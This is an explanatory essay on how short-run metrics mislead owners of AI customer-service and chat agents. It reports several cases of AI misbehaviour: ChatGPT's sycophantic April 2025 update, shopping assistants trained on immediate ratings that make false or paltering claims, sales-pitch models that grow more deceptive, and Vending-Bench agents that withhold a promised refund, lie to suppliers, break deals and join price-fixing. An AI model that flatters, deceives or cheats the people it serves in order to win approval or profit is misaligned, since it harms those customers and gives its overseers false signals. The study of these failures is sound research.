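Overall satisfaction has fallen by about seven points, even though the assistant seems better than the remaining human agents, scoring 80% to their 75%. The owner would notice the problem if she compared the new overall figure with the old one, or gave the assistant and the staff a random mix of the same questions.

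Surveys also miss people who give up. Suppose an agent solves 850 of 1,000 problems. A fifth of the customers it helped answer a survey at the end of the chat, but only a twentieth of the others do, because most have already closed the window. The company gets 170 happy replies and seven or eight unhappy ones, so it reports 96% satisfaction although the agent solved 85% of the problems. If the agent gets worse, the satisfaction score will fall much less than the share of problems solved.

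A closed ticket shows only that a conversation has ended. *When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing* (2026), a brief from the consulting firm Bain, describes a man named Rob who lost his phone, wiped it remotely, found it and then needed his phone company to reconnect it. The company's chatbot would not help until he signed in, which required a code texted to the phone that didn't work. He eventually reached a human agent, who couldn't help either. After two hours he gave up and went to a store, where a technician solved the problem in under five minutes.

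If the phone company counted Rob's chat as closed when he stopped typing, its records would show one completed chat and one very quick repair. Bain blames a metric called the deflection rate, the share of contacts that an automated system keeps from reaching human staff. Deflection saves money whether the customer found an answer or gave up. But Rob's human agent also failed him by following the script she had been trained on, so a company can do this kind of damage without AI.

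Counting repeat contacts is better, because a customer whose problem remains will often come back. But the company has to recognise returning customers, or someone who chats on Monday and phones on Thursday may be counted as two people with one problem each. The count also doesn't include customers who look for help elsewhere. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* mentions a 2024 report suggesting that people were searching online for answers to avoid using a chatbot.

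The rate of repeat contacts can also fall because more people ask easy questions. Suppose 20 of every 100 contacts lead to a second one. The company then introduces an assistant that replies instantly, and people ask it another 33 questions that they wouldn't have queued to ask and that need no follow-up. Now 20 of 133 contacts lead to a second one, so the rate has dropped from 20% to about 15%. That is a 25% fall, the same as Klarna's, although nobody with a difficult problem has received better help. Klarna's rate may have fallen for a better reason, such as the more accurate answers the company described, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

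Lost sales are the hardest to connect to a chat, and Bain considers a missed renewal a year later almost impossible to trace. Even a company that matched every chat to later purchases could misjudge the chat's effect. People who contact customer service have usually had a problem, and they may also use the product more than others do. If they leave more often than customers who never got in touch, the chat may not be the reason. Contacting them again after a few weeks would at least show whether their problem had been solved.

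### Surveys of customers and companies

Evidence from other companies shows that many people dislike automated service and that many firms have had trouble with it, but there is less evidence on whether customers leave. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports a consumer survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for collecting customer feedback. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, a failure rate four times that for AI in general. Part of the gap may exist because people who use AI for their own purposes can pick tasks it does well, while a customer with a billing problem gets whatever the company provides. The comparison also leaves out human agents, who fail some customers too, and customers who saw no benefit from a chat may still stay with the company for years.

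The communications company Sinch commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicated with customers. ITPro reports that respondents gave governance failures as the reason, chiefly the exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%) and the lack of a way to audit what the agent had done (16%). An owner can notice a leak of personal data in a day, and the survey mostly records failures that somebody caught rather than hidden damage. A rollback may also mean removing one feature or returning to an earlier version. Almost all respondents (98%) planned to spend more on AI that year.

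Some companies report good results. Bain praises the travel website Booking.com for treating service as a way to win more business from its customers rather than as a cost to minimise. Booking's service costs per reservation fell by roughly 10% in a year when bookings grew at a double-digit rate, and its satisfaction scores rose. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer inquiries. According to IBTimes UK, Ingka retrained many of its 8,500 affected employees as interior design advisers instead of dismissing them, and its interior design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. These examples suggest that automation and good service can go together. However, neither account includes data on whether customers stayed longer, so the evidence for both companies' success consists of the same kinds of figures as Klarna's.

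Sinch also found that rollbacks were more common, at 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argues that these companies see their failures sooner rather than fail more often. Sinch sells communications infrastructure and has an interest in persuading companies that they need better monitoring. Companies with mature safeguards may also just have more agents to withdraw. If Morris is right, though, some companies that have never withdrawn an agent have problems they haven't noticed.

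## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: good test results and a missed change in behaviour

Outsiders can't tell whether Klarna lost customers despite its good service figures. OpenAI, which built the assistant with Klarna, has explained how good figures led it to misjudge its own product. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

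OpenAI is the owner in this case and ChatGPT is the agent. The short-run metrics were users' ratings and how often people came back. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after releasing the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

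### Training on users' approval

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

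An invented example shows how a modest change could do this. Someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer wins as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which is true while w is below one-third. At a weight of 30%, training still favours honesty. At 40%, it favours flattery.

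The example also shows why testing changes one at a time can fail. The April update included changes to ChatGPT's memory and to the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose two changes each move 20% of the weight from the primary signal to something that favours agreeable answers. Either change alone leaves honesty ahead, but together they move 40%, which may be enough to put agreeableness ahead. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, but only as an early assessment.

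People also rate advice when they read it, before they know whether it was any good. Researchers have isolated this weakness in a controlled experiment with a shopping assistant. In its first statement after withdrawing the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

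### The decision to launch

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on a small number of users in an A/B test. Employees came to call the winning version HH.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
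| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were likelier to return daily |
| Spot checks | Experts' impressions after using the model | Some testers felt that something was off |

OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which engineers had just trained the model to earn, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. Whether users came back each day was more independent evidence. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but users may also come back because it praises them.

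The spot checks, which OpenAI calls vibe checks, produced a warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some thought the model felt slightly off and others worried about its tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. The decision-makers may then have had only vague concerns to weigh against several favourable numbers.

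OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The decision is easier to defend given what the company knew at the time. Testers' impressions are subjective, and we can't tell from either account how often their earlier misgivings had proved groundless. But a short delay to test for flattery would have done little harm, and such a test was possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

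### Flattery that users noticed within two days

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

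HH could draw many complaints even though users in the A/B test had liked it, because an average can hide a minority who strongly dislike a product, and a small test may include very few of them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them disliked the new tone enough to complain in public, there would be 50,000 complaints, but a test with 10,000 users would include only about one such person.

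The harm appeared quickly and was easy to trace to the update. Users could see the flattery in the answers, it became noticeably worse in the week of the release, and anyone could post an example.

### Harm that took months to see

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI again had clear figures for the gains but none for sycophancy.

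Signs of a more serious problem had appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. The senders would presumably have given ChatGPT top marks on a satisfaction survey.

OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Even a large, long A/B test would have missed this harm, since nobody was measuring it.

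Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't establish how common such crises are, or what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT, but they do show that people were in serious trouble during conversations that the company's metrics would have counted as ordinary use.

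Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which began in the autumn of 2024, had given another hint. It combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long study of 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, an owner who judges the product by how often people return would count these users among its successes.

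In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. In October it released another update to help ChatGPT recognise people in distress. This came six months after the emails to Altman, whereas the company had acted on the flattery within a weekend.

### What 0.07% of users means

In late October OpenAI published an estimate of how many users might be in trouble. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the number of people was

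0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000.

In a test group of 10,000 users, the same rate would mean seven people. If a new version raised the rate by a tenth, to 0.077%, the group would have, on average, less than one extra case. For an 80% chance of detecting such an increase, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million users on each version and would have to check all of them for signs of distress. Among 800 million users, that increase would add 56,000 people.

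The 0.07% is the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the cause. Some people have these conditions in any week, and some of them use ChatGPT. If 0.06% of users would have shown the signs without ChatGPT, its effect would be 0.01%, or 80,000 people. If 0.07% would have shown them anyway, ChatGPT would have had no overall effect. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, as Google did with its ads. The estimate also dates from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how people fared with the more sycophantic versions.

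The number of people with genuine symptoms is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users have symptoms, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and more than two-fifths of the people flagged would have no symptoms.

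The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the number of people affected by the chatbot's risks at about three million a week. This total seems to come from adding OpenAI's estimates for signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%), self-harm (0.15%) and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%). OpenAI notes that these groups overlap, so the total counts some people more than once. It also includes everyone who shows these signs, whether or not the chatbot put them at risk.

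### New rules for launches

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes to how it reviews updates:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Spot checks and interactive testing count for more in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, who give direct feedback before the general release.
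- Offline evaluations and A/B tests cover more kinds of behaviour, including how well a model follows OpenAI's published principles.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised in its earlier statement to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using user feedback. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models.

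There is good evidence that ChatGPT improved. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots less well.

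OpenAI's own figures show a larger improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, it scored the October version of GPT-5 at 92% and the 15 August version at 27%. OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to judge the answers, so some of the gain may reflect the model following the guidelines more closely rather than helping users more. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses in this area from the October version than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the right answer was often a matter of judgement.

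It is harder to show that the launch review improved. OpenAI released GPT-5 three months after promising the changes, and according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), it was then still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. The 27% score comes from conversations chosen for their difficulty, so ordinary users would have fared much better. Even so, the model OpenAI released under its new rules had a serious weakness, which the company discovered within about two months because it had started to look for it.

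GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was again pursuing a measure on which HH had done well, though this doesn't prove that it broke its promise about long-term satisfaction.

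A later outside test was less encouraging. In October 2026 Common Sense Media's safety institute rated ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, an "unacceptable risk". The chatbot suggested no source of help in response to a quarter of the more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The test concerned the safeguards that OpenAI had been working on since 2025, though it did not measure flattery.

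### Lawsuits over a model OpenAI has retired

OpenAI's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to about 800 million that autumn, so any damage to its reputation is hard to see in those numbers. The damage to its legal position is easier to see, because the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company in August 2025 and other families followed. In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By June the proceeding included at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

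The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and worsened users' mental health. The coordination of their cases is not evidence for or against these claims. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists unsettled questions that could decide the cases, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether constitutional free speech protection covers its answers.

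State governments have also taken up the issue. In late 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

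Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion, making a similar allegation about "sycophantic responses". The state based that figure on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or have access to it, so the figure is not an estimate of the damage done by sycophancy.

These allegations had not been established in court as of October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving its safeguards.

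A court could hold OpenAI liable without deciding how much of the harm came from the April update, or even from sycophancy. HH was in general use for less than a week, while one family's complaint concerns conversations from January 2024 to July 2025. The states' complaints also cover children's data, medical advice and the behaviour of autonomous agents.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. More than eight months later, on 27 October, another family sued over medical advice they allege the model gave their daughter, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

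## A shopping assistant rated before and after the customer learns the outcome

ChatGPT users who rated advice before following it were partly guessing how it would turn out, and an assistant's words can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from customers' judgments right after the conversation, and the other from judgments made once they knew whether their purchase met their needs.

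### Two ways to value a conversation

OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal is an example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training.

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking an 8K screen (a very high resolution), and let U(s) be how well the customer's decision turns out in that state. In simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define two values:

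foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Each sum runs over all possible states. The probabilities b(s) are the customer's beliefs after the conversation. The probabilities w(s) come from a model that simulates the outcome without access to what the assistant told her.

Suppose the customer insists on an 8K screen and none of the televisions on offer has one. A perfect purchase is worth 1, a useless one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant admits that no television has 8K, she buys nothing. If it claims that the cheapest one does and she is 90% convinced, she buys it and expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer in foresight, by 0.8 to 0, but lower in hindsight, by −1 to 0, because it only changed what she believed about the television.

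### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues' shop offers three products of the same kind, such as laptops or refrigerators, each with a price and eight features. The assistant has the product information, but the customer has to ask for it. Some entries are blank, so the assistant may not know whether a product has the feature she needs.

The customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 gives 0.8.

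The customers in training were simulated too. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, played a customer who visited two shops, decided what to buy in each and chose the shop with the better service. To train the hindsight version, the researchers told this customer whether its purchases met the requirement before it chose between the shops. The assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and learned from 10,000 such comparisons.

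In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television and wanted the cheapest one that qualified. Televisions A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B cost $1,010 but had no resolution listed. The version trained on immediate judgments correctly identified A and C as 8K, but claimed that B was too and recommended it. It also claimed that B could play 3D films, although the product information showed that it couldn't. The customer bought B, believing she had found an 8K television for $428 less than C. The hindsight version recommended C, which gave her a utility of 1.

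Over the whole test, customers gave the smaller assistant trained on immediate judgments an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5, but their true utility averaged −0.71. Since only a failed purchase counts below zero, at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Customers were told to reserve the lowest score for misleading information and the highest for accurate answers, but they couldn't check accuracy. The version trained with hindsight received an average rating of about 3.8, and its customers' true utility averaged 0.18.

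Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. The effect also spread beyond the training task. On a standard test of telling real answers from made-up ones, the larger assistant scored 57% before training, 50% (about as well as guessing) after training on immediate judgments about shopping, and 58% after hindsight training.

### What people thought of the two assistants

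The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each version in each scenario. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the assistant had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

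| Training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight judgments | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people using each version, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05 between the immediate ratings. An owner who looked only at those ratings would think the assistants equally good, or slightly prefer the one whose customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Immediate ratings of the hindsight version were correlated with true utility, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other version. The ratings were therefore less informative about the assistant that was harming customers.

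Participants spent about five minutes on the study, received $1.10, and did not get a television. They learned the outcome moments after deciding, so the experiment shows the effect of knowing the outcome but not the effect of time. A real customer who discovers the problem three months later may have forgotten what the assistant told her and may blame the manufacturer.

The answers people read came from only ten scenarios, but the statistical tests treated each shopper as independent, so the tests overstate how certain the results would be for other products. The gap in later ratings is more than one point out of five, so it probably wouldn't vanish if the study covered more products, though it could shrink.

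The owner of a real shop would soon notice some of this damage anyway, because customers would be returning nearly two-thirds of what they bought. Bad advice about a restaurant or a course is easier to miss because a diner can't return a meal.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers independent evidence on ratings. Participants received help from good or bad AI advisers, and only some of them learned how the advice turned out. Those who learned the outcome rated the good advisers as more reliable and more likeable than the bad ones. Among the others, the quality of the help had no significant effect on reliability ratings, although they noticed differences in how deceptive the conversational advisers seemed.

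Learning the outcome didn't always protect people from further bad advice. When the adviser gave only hints, reliance on bad hints fell from 29% to 4%. When it argued its case in conversation, the share of disagreements the bad adviser won fell from 61% to 42%, but this drop was not statistically significant. An owner may therefore learn from later ratings which assistant is worse while some of her customers still follow its advice.

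### When "yes" stops being informative

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), the same research group, returned to the simulated shop to find out what the assistant had learned from immediate judgments. They took the cheapest product in each scenario, varied only what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

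| Product information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the product information confirmed the feature 73% of the time when the untrained assistant said "yes". After training, this fell to 39%, only slightly better than the one-third a customer could expect without asking.

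The researchers estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had deteriorated much less than its claims to customers, so the assistant hadn't simply become worse at reading product information. The title of their paper refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth.

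Some of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. Before training on immediate judgments, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, the drop was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for claims without evidence. An owner who checked only for false statements would miss the kind of answer associated with the largest drop.

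### Sales pitches trained to win customers

An owner might train an agent on sales instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing one-paragraph pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and was told to stay true to the product descriptions. Twenty customers, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the pitches they would buy from. The customers' biographies came from a collection that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

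El and Zou trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o look for deceptive pitches. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though there was no mention of silicone in the product description.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons against the untrained model's, 6.3 points above an even split, and deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from the variant with comments, in which Llama won 55.9% of comparisons and the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

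That is about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of the three rounds it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training. This result alone is very weak evidence that training on sales made the model more deceptive.

El and Zou found a clearer increase when they repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In the variant with comments, the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher in every check of the trained model than in any check of the untrained one. Qwen gained slightly more sales than Llama with these customers, but its share of deceptive pitches barely increased, from 1.17% to 1.24%.

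Even Llama's clearer increase in deception is too small to explain most of its extra sales. The trained model won about 57 of every 100 comparisons instead of 50, but only about one more pitch in 100 was deceptive. The rest of the gain may have come from livelier writing or exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't flag.

False claims increased far more in Liang and colleagues' shop than in El and Zou's study, probably because the shop's customer asked about one feature and wouldn't buy without it. A false "yes" could therefore decide the sale. El and Zou's customers had no such requirement, so a pitch could persuade them without false claims.

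El and Zou ran the same kind of experiment with election speeches and social media posts, and the results varied. With the original customers' biographies, the share of Qwen's posts containing figures that were not in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after training with comments. For Llama's posts, the share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The researchers also asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products. People chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. But they never received a product, so their choices resemble the ratings that Liang and colleagues collected before revealing the outcome. The experiment shows that more persuasive pitches can also be more deceptive, but nobody measured returns, complaints or later purchases, so it doesn't show that the deception later harms the seller. El and Zou add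 that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might make a model trained on their choices more honest.

### What hindsight training leaves out

Delaying the rating helps only with facts that the customer later learns. In another of Liang and colleagues' conversations, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight version of the assistant told her that only A qualified. She bought it and would later have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, without learning that she had paid $180 too much. The shop would have recorded a larger sale and a satisfied customer.

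Liang and colleagues tried a fuller form of hindsight, in which the simulated customer receives all the product information before giving a rating. This brought ratings closer to true utility. Real owners can seldom give customers this information, because customers don't usually learn about the products they didn't buy.

Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulation covers more time, its comparison of two assistants approaches the one that a customer who knew the whole future would make. If a benefit next period is worth γ times the same benefit now, a simulation of the present and the next N periods leaves out at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the total value at stake. If an owner counts a dollar next month as worth 99 cents today, simulating the next 12 months could leave out as much as 0.99¹³, or 88%, of that value, and simulating the next ten years could still leave out 30%. These are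 worst cases, and customers discover most bad purchases much sooner. But the guarantee is weakest for slow losses, such as those of the shop that broke even on its agent only after three years.

Simulating further into the future wouldn't capture a loss that the simulation leaves out. The outcome in these experiments was whether one product suited one customer. If she warns her friends or complains to a regulator, the shop loses some of its reputation, which the training didn't account for. Reputation is then a missing attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and the training rewards the assistant for protecting it only where honesty to the customer happens to do so. The owner would have to anticipate the loss and estimate its size to include it.

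Simulated outcomes needn't be very accurate to improve on immediate judgments. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that simulated outcomes with the assistant's own, smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The smaller model made more mistakes about outcomes, but the assistant couldn't exploit those mistakes by telling customers something false.

The simulated judge matters more because its preferences are used to train the assistant. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choices of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and all ten matched. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

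Researchers working on other tasks have had mixed results with simulated people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that a model kept the gains from its training when psychiatrists played the patients. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the improvement in every clinical category, but not its size. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training with simulated users to a simpler method based on real conversations. Only training with the most human-like simulator consistently matched or beat the simpler method.

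Real people can also react to a trained assistant in ways nobody simulated. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used simulated users who could become impatient to train an assistant to ask useful questions. Real participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. An owner can use a simulation to choose between two assistants, but it predicts poorly how many customers she will lose.

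It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Liang and colleagues' paper, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, tested small assistants in the same three settings of shopping, restaurants and courses. A much larger model might make fewer clumsy false claims and more misleading true ones. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that size alone doesn't stop a model from learning to please users.

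Owners can also look for regret in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts a case only if the user links the regret to something they did because of the AI's guidance. It excludes regret over a factual error or over a decision the user attributes to someone else. This avoids blaming the assistant for every bad decision people discuss with it, but, like counting complaints, this method misses customers who leave without explaining why.

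## Simulated businesses: agents that withhold refunds and agents that build trust

The simulated customers who rated the shopping assistants visited each shop only once, so a shop could not lose repeat business by misleading them. In other researchers' simulations, an agent runs a whole business for months, so customers it treats badly have time to stop buying, if the designers made that possible.

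### A year with a vending machine

The best known of these simulations is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. It gave an agent $500, a vending machine and an email account, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. Early agents often failed at these tasks before customer relations could matter. One wrongly believed its stock had arrived, couldn't fill the machine, declared the business closed and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

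According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs also runs an Arena, in which several agents operate rival machines and can email and trade with one another.

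Andon Labs tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year, but does not suggest cheating anyone. According to a summary of a talk by Lukas Petersson, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs became interested in whether an environment can reveal misconduct that the agent wasn't asked to commit.

A balance after 12 months captures more delayed effects than thumbs-up ratings or tickets closed, but it still leaves out any that haven't made or lost the business money by the last day.

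### The $3.50 refund

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how a simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. The agent promised her a $3.50 refund. In its private reasoning, it then weighed the money against the time more emails would take, and it never paid her. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

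Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59 on average, a record at the time, against $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3. Withheld refunds can explain only a little of that lead. Even $500 in withheld refunds would be about a fifth of the difference. The agent also bargained hard with suppliers, sometimes by lying. It got a 40% price cut from one supplier after claiming to be a loyal customer who bought from nobody else.

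Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The article says the record came from a competition between agents, but it also says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, so the record probably comes from runs without rivals.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its Arena rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Some of the agreements Opus 5 proposed or joined would have been price-fixing in a real market.

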